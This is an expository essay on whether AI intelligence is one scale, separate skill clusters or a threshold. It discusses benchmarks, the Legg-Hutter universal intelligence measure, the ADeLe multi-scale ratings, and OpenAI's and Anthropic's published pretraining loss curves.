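# Intelligence at high capability levels: a continuum or separate clusters of skill

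## What the question asks

Intelligence is, roughly, the capacity to use information to reach goals. People, animals and AI systems all have some of it, and researchers in psychology, philosophy and computer science have long disagreed about how to compare one mind with another. On the single-scale view, one number can rank minds, approximately, by intelligence. On the cluster view, abilities fall into groups that a mind can gain or lack separately, so a high rank in one group is weak evidence of ability in the others. On the threshold view, a system either has general intelligence or lacks it, however good it is at particular tasks.

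Writers on AI often describe this dispute as a choice between a "continuum" and something "discrete", but both words are ambiguous. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) places AI systems on a continuum with a single axis, according to their average performance across every task a computer could in principle simulate. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) also defends a continuum, but there the word means a space with many dimensions, in which a bacterium, a crow and a language model occupy different regions. Neither work relies much on a sharp boundary between intelligent and unintelligent systems, but they disagree about whether one number is enough to describe a system's intelligence. "Discrete" can mean that skills are separate from one another, that they arrive suddenly, or that a line divides general minds from narrow ones.

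The question combines three others. Can one number describe a mind's abilities, or does it take many? Do abilities grow smoothly or in jumps? Is general intelligence a matter of degree, or something a system either has or lacks? Answering one of these does not answer the others.

### How developers make and test a model

Much of the recent evidence comes from large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. These models are networks of simple processing units joined by connections of adjustable strength, called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two stages of training that produce their skills, which nobody programs by hand.

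In pretraining, the network processes billions or trillions of examples. For text, it predicts the next piece. When it predicts badly, the training algorithm adjusts the weights so that the prediction would have been slightly better. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and leaves the model with a broad base of information about whatever the data covered.

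Post-training then makes the model useful. Developers may train it further on examples from one field, such as radiological images, or use reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. The reward can come from human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check that the answer is right. Bengio and colleagues report that in the year to early 2026 gains came increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer before answering, rather than from larger models alone. This matters for the single-scale view because post-training can improve a model's programming without improving its geography, whereas pretraining trains the model on everything in the data at once.

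Developers and outside testers measure what AI models can do with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks. A benchmark can distinguish between models only if its tasks are neither too hard nor too easy for them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, point out that OpenAI's early models GPT and GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was much stronger. Two far later models, o1 and o3, would both come close to full marks on WinoGrande, an easy test of common sense, although they also differ in ability. Most benchmarks become too easy within years or even months, and some lose their value earlier because the questions have leaked into the training data. Bengio and colleagues add that good scores often overstate how useful a system will be in real work.

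### One number or many

Three hypothetical systems each attempt the same two tasks, and each task is marked out of 100. The last three columns show the two marks averaged in three standard ways.

| System | Task 1 | Task 2 | Ordinary average | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 40 | 65 | 60 | 55.4 |
| B | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| C | 95 | 70 | 82.5 | 81.5 | 80.6 |

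C beats A and B on both tasks, so C ranks first under any method that gives credit for higher marks, whichever task matters more. The order of A and B depends on how the tasks are weighted. If the first task carries a share *w* of the weight, A's weighted average is 40 + 50*w* and B's is always 60, so A is ahead when *w* is above 0.4 and B is ahead when it is below. Until somebody chooses the weights, there is no fact about which of the two is better overall.

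Even with equal weights, the ranking of A and B depends on the type of average. A leads B on the ordinary average, ties on the geometric mean (the square root of the product of the two marks) and loses on the harmonic mean, because the last two penalise uneven profiles. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) applies the same idea to leading AI models and finds that systems with high ordinary averages across cognitive domains score far lower when unevenness is penalised.

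The example of two marks is a simple one, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that the same difficulty applies to minds in general, which face an enormous variety of goals in an enormous variety of environments. Any method that yields a precise score must first divide those goals and environments into types and weight them. For every such method, they expect there is another that is about equally plausible and gives a very different result. They conclude that intelligence has many dimensions and that any method of reducing them to one is arbitrary.

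"Smarter" can still have a meaning if intelligence has more than one dimension. Some critics of superintelligence disagree, including the technology writer Kevin Kelly, who argued that multiple dimensions make "smarter than humans" meaningless. CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a blog post from Princeton University, replies with an example from baseball. Playing centre field takes running, throwing, hitting and judging pitches, yet every professional centre fielder is better at it than the post's author, because the professional is better at each component. C has the same relation to A and B. Many dimensions give a partial ranking, which orders some pairs and leaves others unordered.

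How much the unordered pairs matter depends on how common they are. If systems that did well on one task nearly always did well on the others, most pairs would look like C and B, and almost any sensible weighting would give the same order. In people, test scores tend to rise and fall together, and psychologists summarise the shared part as a general factor. Among real AI models, at least some pairs are unordered. Ho and colleagues fitted one capability number to each of 179 models and compared predicted with actual scores. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on a programming benchmark, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which mixes text and images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that the companies optimise for different things, and their single number still predicted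 scores on most well-sampled benchmarks fairly well.

Superintelligence, the extreme case, means a system far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The mathematician I. J. Good described such a machine in 1965, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term its usual sense in a 2014 book. Genewein and colleagues set a higher bar. They say the system should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with 2010 technology, and do so in perhaps a tenth of the time.

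None of these definitions requires a single scale. A superintelligence would compare to humanity roughly as C compares to A and B. The phrase "nearly all" makes the weighting of tasks matter again, but only slightly. Suppose a system leads the best humans by 30 points on 99 tasks and trails them by 30 on one. Its weighted average is still higher as long as that one task carries less than half of the total weight. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that AI will reach this level in every area, and expect people to keep some advantages for as long as machines and brains have different architectures. That is a prediction about what developers will build, and the concept of superintelligence remains coherent even if the prediction is right.

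### Jumps and thresholds

A ranking by intelligence does not determine how quickly intelligence grows. Chilson and Schwitzgebel illustrate this with the "intelligence explosion", the idea that AI which improves AI could set off runaway progress. This forecast presupposes a scale, because a graph of exponential growth in intelligence needs intelligence on its vertical axis. But progress on that scale could follow a curve of any shape.

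Whether growth looks smooth also depends on what the tester records. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the simplest case, in which a hidden score climbs steadily but the test records only whether it has passed a mark, so the result jumps from 0 to 1. Long answers can also make steady progress look like a sudden new ability. If a problem has ten steps and earns credit only when all ten are right, a model that gets each step right half the time solves about one problem in a thousand. At 80 per cent per step it solves about 11 per cent of problems, and at 95 per cent it solves about 60 per cent.

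Some jumps remain under a better measure, however. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported leaps but not others. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, followed small language models through training and recorded the probability that each gave to the correct next word or symbol, which can take any value between 0 and 1. On a task that required the model to repeat an earlier pattern, the probability stayed very low for a long time and then rose sharply between one saved copy of the model and the next, whereas prediction error over all text typically falls smoothly during such training. These models were tiny by current standards and the tasks very narrow, so the result shows that real jumps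 happen but not how common they are in large systems.

Another question is whether general intelligence has a threshold. Thane Ruthenis, in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take on Alignment*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, holds that a system is "either an AGI, or it isn't, with nothing in-between" (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence). Ruthenis argues by analogy with computers. A computer that can run any program, given enough time and memory, differs in kind from one that cannot, and Ruthenis thinks minds either have a comparable universality or lack it. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that generality comes in degrees, because even the simplest goal-seeking creature succeeds in some environments and no finite creature succeeds in all.

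That argument is sound, but it rules out less than it may seem to. *General Intelligence*, a reference article first written for the website Arbital, warns against concluding that nothing remarkable separates people from chimpanzees just because no mind is perfectly general. Generality can vary continuously and still increase very steeply over part of its range.

The answers can combine freely, as hypothetical systems show. Suppose an office assistant consisted of twenty separate programs, one for translation, one for scheduling, one for accounts and so on, each with its own engineers. If every program improved by one point a month, and halting work on one had no effect on the others, the assistant would have many abilities that all grew smoothly, but no single number would summarize what it could do.

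Success at every task, for a hypothetical machine, depends only on how many steps it can hold in a plan. Each redesign doubles that number, from 4 to 8 to 16, so the machine's single ability grows in jumps, and one number ranks all its versions perfectly. But none of these jumps has to mark the start of general intelligence, since the 16-step version may just do more of what the 8-step version did.

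A threshold can also appear where growth is smooth. One reader of Ruthenis's essay suggested a comparison with a geometric series, a sum in which each term is *r* times the one before. Suppose every idea a system has leads, on average, to *r* further ideas. One starting idea then yields 2 ideas in total when *r* is 0.5, 5 when it is 0.8 and 10 when it is 0.9. At *r* = 1 the total has no limit. So even if *r* rises smoothly, the system changes in kind when *r* reaches 1. Whether minds contain anything like *r* is an empirical question.

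Some people who write about AI hold mixed positions. *Is "Intelligence" a Simple Scalar Quantity?*, from the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, answers no and argues that a qualitative gap could open between AI and people like the one between people and chimpanzees. Genewein and colleagues use a single theoretical score but expect real systems to be jagged, far above people at some tasks and below them at others.

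Other combinations of views are more habit than logical necessity. In *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025) describe "realists", who believe in one universal capacity, and "pluralists", who believe in many that resist comparison. They find that realists tend to read a sudden new ability in a larger model as a real leap in reasoning, while pluralists tend to attribute it to the pass mark used in scoring. But a pluralist can also accept the jumps as real. If skills are separate, each may well appear at a different time, so abrupt arrivals of narrow skills, like those Baherwani and colleagues recorded, fit the cluster view at least as well as the single-scale view.

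### Why deriving facts belongs here

Competence in a field is partly knowledge. A doctor who reasons brilliantly but knows no pharmacology will prescribe badly. So whether one general process could cover every field depends on how much of that knowledge it could produce when needed.

A fact is derivable for a given system if it follows from information the system already has and the system can work it out with the time and resources available. For example, anyone who knows the calendar rules can derive the day of the week on which 1 March 2150 will fall. If most useful facts were derivable, a strong enough reasoner could do without separate bodies of knowledge for chemistry, law and geography. Its scores in different fields would rise together as its reasoning improved, much as the single-scale view predicts. Otherwise, the system would have to learn, look up or measure the facts of each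 field separately, and it could excel in one field while lacking the knowledge needed in another.

AI researchers already treat the balance between reasoning and stored knowledge as a practical matter. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI, told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that pretraining does two unrelated things. It gives the network knowledge, and it makes the network intelligent. Karpathy suspects that the knowledge holds models back because they rely on it too much, and would like to remove some of it and keep a "cognitive core" of problem-solving methods. This core could look up facts, so it would not have to derive everything. The proposal assumes that the methods can be separated from the facts and carry over from one field to another.

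*General Intelligence* makes a similar assumption about skills. For example, an AI that can drive blue cars is nearly able to drive red ones, because the underlying work is the same. It is much harder to judge how far apart two real fields are, such as engineering and understanding human psychology, and the article treats this as an open factual question.

The same article describes a limit that applies to any mind, which is that no amount of general ability can make up for lacking certain small pieces of knowledge. For example, someone might choose a long random string of characters and publish only its hash, a code that is easy to compute from the string but, if the method is secure, practically impossible to reverse. That person can name the string at once, while a far more intelligent system that has only the hash cannot, even with a computer the size of the physical universe.

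## Ranking minds on one scale or several

To rank two systems with different strengths, we first have to weight the tasks. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter made the best-known attempt to derive those weights from mathematics rather than choosing them. Their formula treats intelligence as the ability to reach goals in many different environments and gives any agent a single score.

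### The universal intelligence formula

An agent here is anything that receives signals and chooses actions. After each action, the environment returns an observation and a reward. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, two coins are tossed each round, and the agent earns a dollar if it correctly guesses how many will land heads. With fair coins, always guessing one head wins half the rounds, while always guessing two wins a quarter. If the coins are biased, a good agent notices and changes its guess.

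The formula adds up the agent's success over all environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), where the sum runs over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, a rule that picks the next action after any history of actions, observations and rewards.
- μ is one environment, and E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent collects in μ on average, a number between 0 and 1.
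- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of μ. Each extra bit of description halves it.
- Υ(π) is the agent's universal intelligence, which also lies between 0 and 1.

An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million. Simple environments count for more because Legg and Hutter want to reward the use of Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. For example, most people would continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, and that is the correct answer on an intelligence test, even though a more complicated polynomial fits the same four numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses linking intelligence to performance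 in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as the reason for the weights.

Legg and Hutter estimate how some agents would rank. A random agent scores lowest, apart from agents that try to fail. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue also scores very low, because it can only play chess, which is one environment with a small weight. A crude learner that records which action has brought the most reward after each observation beats Deep Blue, since it can exploit some regularity in almost every environment. A longer memory and planning two steps ahead each improve the score. AIXI, a theoretical agent, scores highest. It considers every computable environment, weights them as the formula does, and always takes the action with the highest expected reward.

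No computer can run AIXI or calculate Υ exactly, because no program can compute K in general. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, tried to turn the definition into a practical test. AI developers can more easily measure other single numbers, such as log-perplexity, a model's average error in predicting text.

### The weights depend on a choice of machine

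The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language or, in Legg and Hutter's terms, on the reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. A maze takes fewer bits to describe on a machine with built-in commands for corridors than on one with built-in commands for prices.

Suppose only two environments exist, a maze and an auction. Agent A scores 0.9 in the maze and 0.2 in the auction, while agent B scores 0.5 and 0.9.

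| Reference machine | Bits for the maze | Bits for the auction | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor machine | 3 | 5 | 0.119 | 0.091 |
| Price machine | 5 | 3 | 0.053 | 0.128 |

A is more intelligent on the corridor machine and B on the price machine, although neither agent has changed.

For many purposes mathematicians can ignore the choice of machine. Program lengths on two machines differ by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that makes one machine imitate the other. But an environment's weight halves with each bit added to its program length, so a difference of ten bits changes the weight about a thousandfold. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that changing the reference machine can change how agents rank, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents, as long as the machines were simple.

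Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how large the effect can be. They constructed a machine that gives most of the weight to one environment. This environment behaves normally while the agent follows some fixed rule, but gives no further reward once the agent breaks it. An AIXI that starts with these weights keeps to the rule, even a pointless one, unless it expects almost no reward from doing so. It therefore never learns that breaking the rule would not end its rewards, and its score under ordinary weights can be arbitrarily close to the minimum.

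The measure is just as easy to manipulate. Leike and Hutter show that for any version of AIXI, there is a machine on which it scores almost 0 while some other agent scores almost 1. There are also machines on which an agent that does nothing scores arbitrarily close to the best possible score. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that extra exploration can protect AIXI from bad starting weights. That improves the agent but does not settle which weights the measure should use.

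Leike and Hutter call these machines unnatural, and their result would matter less if someone could define a natural one. They describe a 2010 attempt by Markus Müller to average over all machines according to how easily each imitates the others. It failed because no stable average exists. Another proposal is to allow only machines that translate easily to and from a standard one, but somebody has to choose the standard. This restriction also would not clearly exclude the rigged machines. For example, by Leike and Hutter's bounds, a machine that makes AIXI follow a rule whenever it expects more than a thousandth of the maximum reward needs only about ten extra bits to run ordinary programs.

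*On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) makes a simpler proposal that has the same difficulty. It would replace intelligence with generality, defined as average performance over a distribution of tasks. This requires no hidden trait or permanent list of tasks, but somebody still has to choose the distribution, which determines how much each task counts. The paper also points out that an average can hide differences between systems. Two systems can have the same average when one fails only trivial tasks and the other fails only the hardest.

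### The argument against a single ranking

Chilson and Schwitzgebel reach a similar conclusion by a philosophical route. They call the single-scale view the linear model, and their argument against it runs as follows:

1. Intelligence is the capacity to use information to reach goals in environments.
2. There are very many types of goal and environment, and a system can do well with some and badly with others.
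3. There is no privileged way to sort goals and environments into types or to weight the types.
4. Any single score therefore rests on an arbitrary choice, and an equally plausible choice would give a very different score.
5. So no single ranking is privileged.

Legg and Hutter would accept the definition in step 1. For step 2, Chilson and Schwitzgebel list things people cannot do, such as detecting electrical fields in water or calculating a hundred digits of pi in their heads. Leike and Hutter's result is good evidence for step 3, because even the most principled weighting available leaves a free choice that can reverse the order of agents.

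I find step 4 the weakest, because an arbitrary choice doesn't have to make much difference. A consumer price index depends on which goods statisticians put in the basket, but if every price doubles, the index doubles whichever basket they chose. Chilson and Schwitzgebel partly allow for this when they say that a single scale loses a lot of information to the extent that abilities correlate weakly. They think the correlations are weak, and cite research on animals and the psychologist Howard Gardner's view that human abilities are largely separate. But people who score well on one mental test tend to score well on others, and researchers would have to measure how far the same is true of AI models.

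Chilson and Schwitzgebel also introduce the idea of "strange intelligence". An intelligence is familiar to the degree that it resembles typical human thinking, either in what it does or in the mechanisms it uses. Because AI systems have a different architecture and no evolutionary history, they expect these systems to combine superhuman skill with errors that few people would make. If they are right, a single absurd mistake or a high IQ test score is only weak evidence about a system's general ability. But a strange mind is not necessarily hard to rank, since it could work in a completely alien way and still beat people at every task.

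### How often one model is better at everything

No agent is better than another in every computable environment. Leike and Hutter prove this by showing that if two agents ever act differently in the same situation, some environment leads both to that situation and then gives one the full reward forever and the other nothing.

One system can be better than another at every task only on a limited list of tasks, and this becomes less likely as the list grows. If a new model had a 95 per cent chance of beating its predecessor on each task, independently, it would win all of 10 tasks about 60 per cent of the time and all of 100 tasks less than 1 per cent of the time. It would still score higher overall under most weightings of the tasks, unless its few losses were very large or on very important tasks.

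When models are compared on only a few measures, one often beats another outright. *PerfArena* (2026) compares 13 models by how efficiently the programs they write run, using measures such as peak memory. One model dominates another if it is significantly better on at least one measure and significantly worse on none. On one set of programming problems, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra dominates 11 of the 12 others and does not differ significantly from the twelfth, Claude Opus 5.5, on any measure. On another set it dominates 10, including its predecessor GPT-5.5, which it beats only on peak memory. A model can thus dominate another while tying with it on every measure but one, and all the measures concern one narrow skill.

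When the tasks are more varied, no single model ranks first. *Beyond Scalar Leaderboards* (2026) uses votes from people who compare two anonymous answers, and scores coding, mathematics and instruction following separately. Three models have no rival that beats them on all three skills, so the choice between them depends on how much weight each skill gets. Every other model has at least one rival that beats it on all three, so it ranks below that rival under any weighting.

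*How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems* (2026) reports that, for 44 recent systems, scores on other benchmarks predicted which of two systems would do better on a given benchmark 83 per cent of the time, where guessing would be right half the time. Some of the wrong predictions must come from noise in the scores of nearly equal systems, so the figure does not measure how often a system that is weaker overall is really better at a particular skill.

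Some of the crossings are real, however. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) finds that voters favor one model over another more decisively when votes are grouped by language and type of task than when they are grouped at random. So two models can look close overall because each is clearly better for different users. Dhar and colleagues likewise find that a model with a higher score on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, does not necessarily do better in such votes. Together, these results suggest that weights matter little when two models are far apart in overall ability, but often decide the order among the leaders.

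Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, deny that intelligence is a single quantity. They also accept that more computing hardware may not always produce smarter AI, and that greater intelligence may not always bring greater power. But they hold that there are levels AI has not reached, and no reason to expect progress to stop near the human range. They point out that human intelligence has many limits too, and it still took people to the moon.

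The reply needs only a partial ranking. People are far ahead of chimpanzees on the tasks that matter for building rockets, however the skills that make up general intelligence should be weighted. The absence of a single scale therefore would not prevent AI from opening a similar gap over people, though this comparison does not show that it will.

### Several continuous scales

Minds can also be ranked on a moderate number of continuous scales, a middle position between a single number and an endless list of tasks. A team including José Hernández-Orallo, who studies how to measure natural and artificial minds, has built such a system, called ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"). *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) describes its 18 scales. Eleven cover general abilities such as logical reasoning, attention and understanding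 other minds, five cover areas of knowledge, and the other two cover how unusual a question is and how much work it involves.

The team first rates the questions on each scale, using written instructions that describe levels from 0 to "5+" with three examples per level. A classic psychology puzzle, in which people must say where Sally will look for a marble that Anne moved while Sally was away, might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. To make levels comparable across scales, the team uses a rule of thumb that about one person in 100 can answer a level 3 question and one in 1,000 a level 4 question, but it has not yet calibrated this properly.

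GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, applied the instructions to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. Five of the researchers rated a sample of 900 and settled their larger disagreements by discussion. GPT-4o's agreement with their ratings averaged 0.86 on an index where scores above 0.7 count as good.

The team calculates a model's ability on each scale from its answers to these questions. For each level of logical reasoning, for example, it uses only the questions that demand no more than that level on every other scale, so that missing chemistry knowledge does not lower the model's logic score. It then plots the model's success rate against the level and fits a smooth falling curve. The ability score is the level at which the model would get half the questions right. Unlike the single capability number that Ho and colleagues fitted, this score does not depend on which other models the researchers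 tested.

In the 2025 preprint, Zhou and colleagues illustrate why several numbers can be better than one. A system with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 faces a task with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The system's average ability is 2.25 and the average demand is 1.25, so the averages would predict success. But comparing each ability with the matching demand predicts failure, because the task needs level 4 of an ability that the system has only at level 2.

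Something similar happens with real benchmarks. One small reasoning model, a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, has abilities of 4.2 to 4.5 on three reasoning scales. It answers 90.5 per cent of the questions correctly on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with low demands, and 13.3 per cent on OlymMATH Hard, where demands are around 4 or 5. It gets 59.1 per cent on GPQA, a science benchmark, slightly less than on the easier half of OlymMATH. GPQA demands less reasoning than that half, but it also demands knowledge of natural and applied science.

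The team trained a separate program for each of 15 language models, using a question's ratings to estimate the model's chance of answering correctly. They scored each program by how often it gave a higher chance of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

| Questions to predict | Average score |
|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 |
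| Questions from new tasks | 0.81 |
| Questions from new benchmarks | 0.75 |

A language model trained to make the same predictions from the text of the questions did about equally well on familiar tasks, but fell to 0.79 on new ones. Predicting from a model's average accuracy scores 0.5, because it gives every question the same chance of a correct answer. This is a weak version of the single-scale view, which could also rate each question by one overall difficulty. Zhou and colleagues report that smaller subsets of their scales predicted much less well than the full set, which is better evidence that several scales help.

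In a 2026 blog post, the ADeLe Team makes the same case against another popular single number, the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take people. The team considers this close to ADeLe's scale for the amount of work in a question, and argues that one such scale explains and predicts much less than many scales do. Other researchers have also begun to use ADeLe's ratings. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) uses them to estimate the risk of a wrong answer before a model responds.

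The 15 profiles also show abilities improving separately. Larger models scored higher mainly on the knowledge scales. Models trained to write out their reasoning before answering gained most in logic, mathematics, picking out relevant information and understanding other minds, and even small ones showed these gains. A small reasoning model can therefore be ahead on some scales while a large model without that training is ahead on others, as the cluster view would predict.

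The choice of scales is still partly a matter of judgement. Zhou and colleagues treat two abilities as distinct if many tasks could require a lot of one and little of the other. This criterion concerns only tasks, so abilities that meet it could still rise together in actual models. The ADeLe Team thinks the initial choice matters little, provided researchers check which scales predict each model's results.

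The current version covers only text, and few of its questions reach level 5. OpenAI's o1, the best model tested, answered 84 per cent of them correctly, so comparing the far stronger models of late 2026 would require harder questions and higher levels.

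## Prediction error as a single measure of AI capability

ADeLe describes a language model with 18 scores. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) to track progress with a single score, log-perplexity. Log-perplexity, also called the loss, is a model's average error when it predicts the next piece of text. Developers measure it after pretraining and before post-training, on text they kept out of the training data.

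### How to calculate log-perplexity

A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model "I really like", looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate", and takes the negative natural logarithm of that probability. The tester repeats this for every token in the test text and averages the results:

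log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(i)

Here N is the number of tokens and p(i) is the probability that the model gave to the correct token in position i.

A token that the model gives a probability of 1 adds no error. Suppose a text has three tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. Their errors are 0.11, 0.69 and 2.30, and the average of these, the log-perplexity, is 1.03. Raising *e* to the power of −1.03 converts this back into a probability, 0.36. This is the geometric mean of the three probabilities, and the 0.1 pulls it well below their ordinary average of 0.5.

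Pachocki treats predicting text as equivalent to compressing it, which means storing it in fewer bits. The equivalence follows from a theorem by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, and one compression method illustrates the link. The sender divides the interval from 0 to 1 among all possible first tokens, giving each a share equal to its probability. The sender then keeps only the share of the actual first token, divides it among the possible second tokens, and so on.

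After the three tokens above, the remaining interval has a width of 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.045. Any number inside it identifies the whole text, and writing one down takes about log₂(1/0.045), or 4.5 bits, plus a bit or two for rounding. A receiver with the same model can recover the tokens by dividing the interval in the same way. Better predictions leave a wider interval, which takes fewer bits to specify. Anyone with a good compressor can also turn it into a predictor by giving higher probabilities to continuations with shorter codes.

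Predicting text well can require some of the abilities associated with intelligence. A model can remove much of its error by learning spelling, grammar and common phrases, but the rest is harder to remove. For example, the next line of a computer program might depend on a value set a hundred lines earlier, and a model that can track that value will predict the line better than one that cannot.

### OpenAI's published values

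Pachocki argues that most techniques in modern AI harness intelligence that comes from one simpler process, training a predictor on a very large body of data, so the field only looks like a collection of techniques for separate abilities. This is close to the single-scale view, at least for the part of a model's ability that comes from pretraining.

To support the argument, Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. The values in the second column come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and the other columns are conversions of those values.

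| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 0.37 | 1.43 |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 0.40 | 1.31 |
| The model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics | about 0.76 | 0.47 | 1.10 |
| Future models, from which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 0.51 to 0.50 | 0.98 to 1.01 |

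If all the models divide text into the same tokens, GPT-3.5 would need about 179 kilobytes to store a million tokens of this code, and the model at 0.76 would need about 137. The saving is modest, given that GPT-3.5 is an early chatbot and the other model solves open problems in mathematics. One possible reason is that most tokens in a program are easy for both models to predict, so a large improvement on the few hard ones barely changes the average.

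The loss is therefore a smooth measure, but Pachocki pairs particular values with new abilities. Both can be true because a smooth average can hide sudden gains on individual tasks. But the loss would be a better guide to the future if researchers knew in advance which abilities go with which values. People can use a thermometer to predict ice because they have seen water freeze many times, whereas each new low in the loss is a value that no earlier model from the same developer has reached. Yudkowsky, quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), commented that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which values. The forecast for 0.68 to 0.70 has the same limitation, because "transformative" could describe many different abilities.

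### The faster fall since early 2026

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to the same data, leaving out an unreleased model (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. Going from 0.76 to between 0.70 and 0.68 would take about five to six months at the newer rate, compared with 2.7 to 3.6 years at the older rate.

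The ratio depends on how the trend is fitted. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, gives METR's range as roughly four to ten times.

The cause of the acceleration matters more for forecasts than the ratio does. In *gw's Shortform* on LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research at once. If so, part of the steep fall is OpenAI catching up, and the rate should slow once it has caught up. Pachocki, by contrast, thinks AI could conceivably bring a rapid series of fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027.

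Anthropic's figures give gw's explanation some support. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published them on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), a reply to Pachocki. The Chinese outlet 机器之心 lists the values in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026, and to 0.225 for an unreleased model in November. Those three points imply that the loss fell by about 0.020 a year in the first period and about twice as fast, 0.043 a year, in the second. Techkoll reports that METR also sees a less distinct acceleration at Anthropic than at OpenAI, and attributes part of the difference to OpenAI's loss staying fairly flat before 2026 while Anthropic's kept falling.

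### Why values from different tests cannot be compared

The losses of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 (0.237) and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra (0.761) can't be compared directly, because each company used its own data and units. Kaplan says that readers can compare only the shapes of the two loss curves (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*).

Some text is easier to predict than other text, so the same model will have a lower loss on tax forms than on poems. The choice of text can also change which of two models ranks first. Suppose model X has a loss of 0.70 on code and 2.50 on novels, while model Y has 0.80 on code and 2.30 on novels. On a test that is nine-tenths code, X has the lower average loss, 0.88 against 0.95. On an even mixture, Y has the lower average, 1.55 against 1.60. A single loss therefore depends on how the material is weighted, as any average score does, and here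 the person who assembles the test text chooses the weights.

Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) object to the common practice of reporting one perplexity for a large mixed collection of text. Their benchmark, *Paloma*, separates text into hundreds of domains.

Loss per token is also hard to compare between models that divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a file equally well, with a total error of 300, but one divides it into 300 tokens and the other into 250. Their losses per token are 1.0 and 1.2. GPT-4o divides text differently from GPT-4, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI's published graph may not correct for this. Dividing the total error by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove the problem.

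Even OpenAI's own models might not be fully comparable with one another. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits its test sample is small. Another criticism is that recent models have trained on more code, so a test on code would exaggerate their progress.

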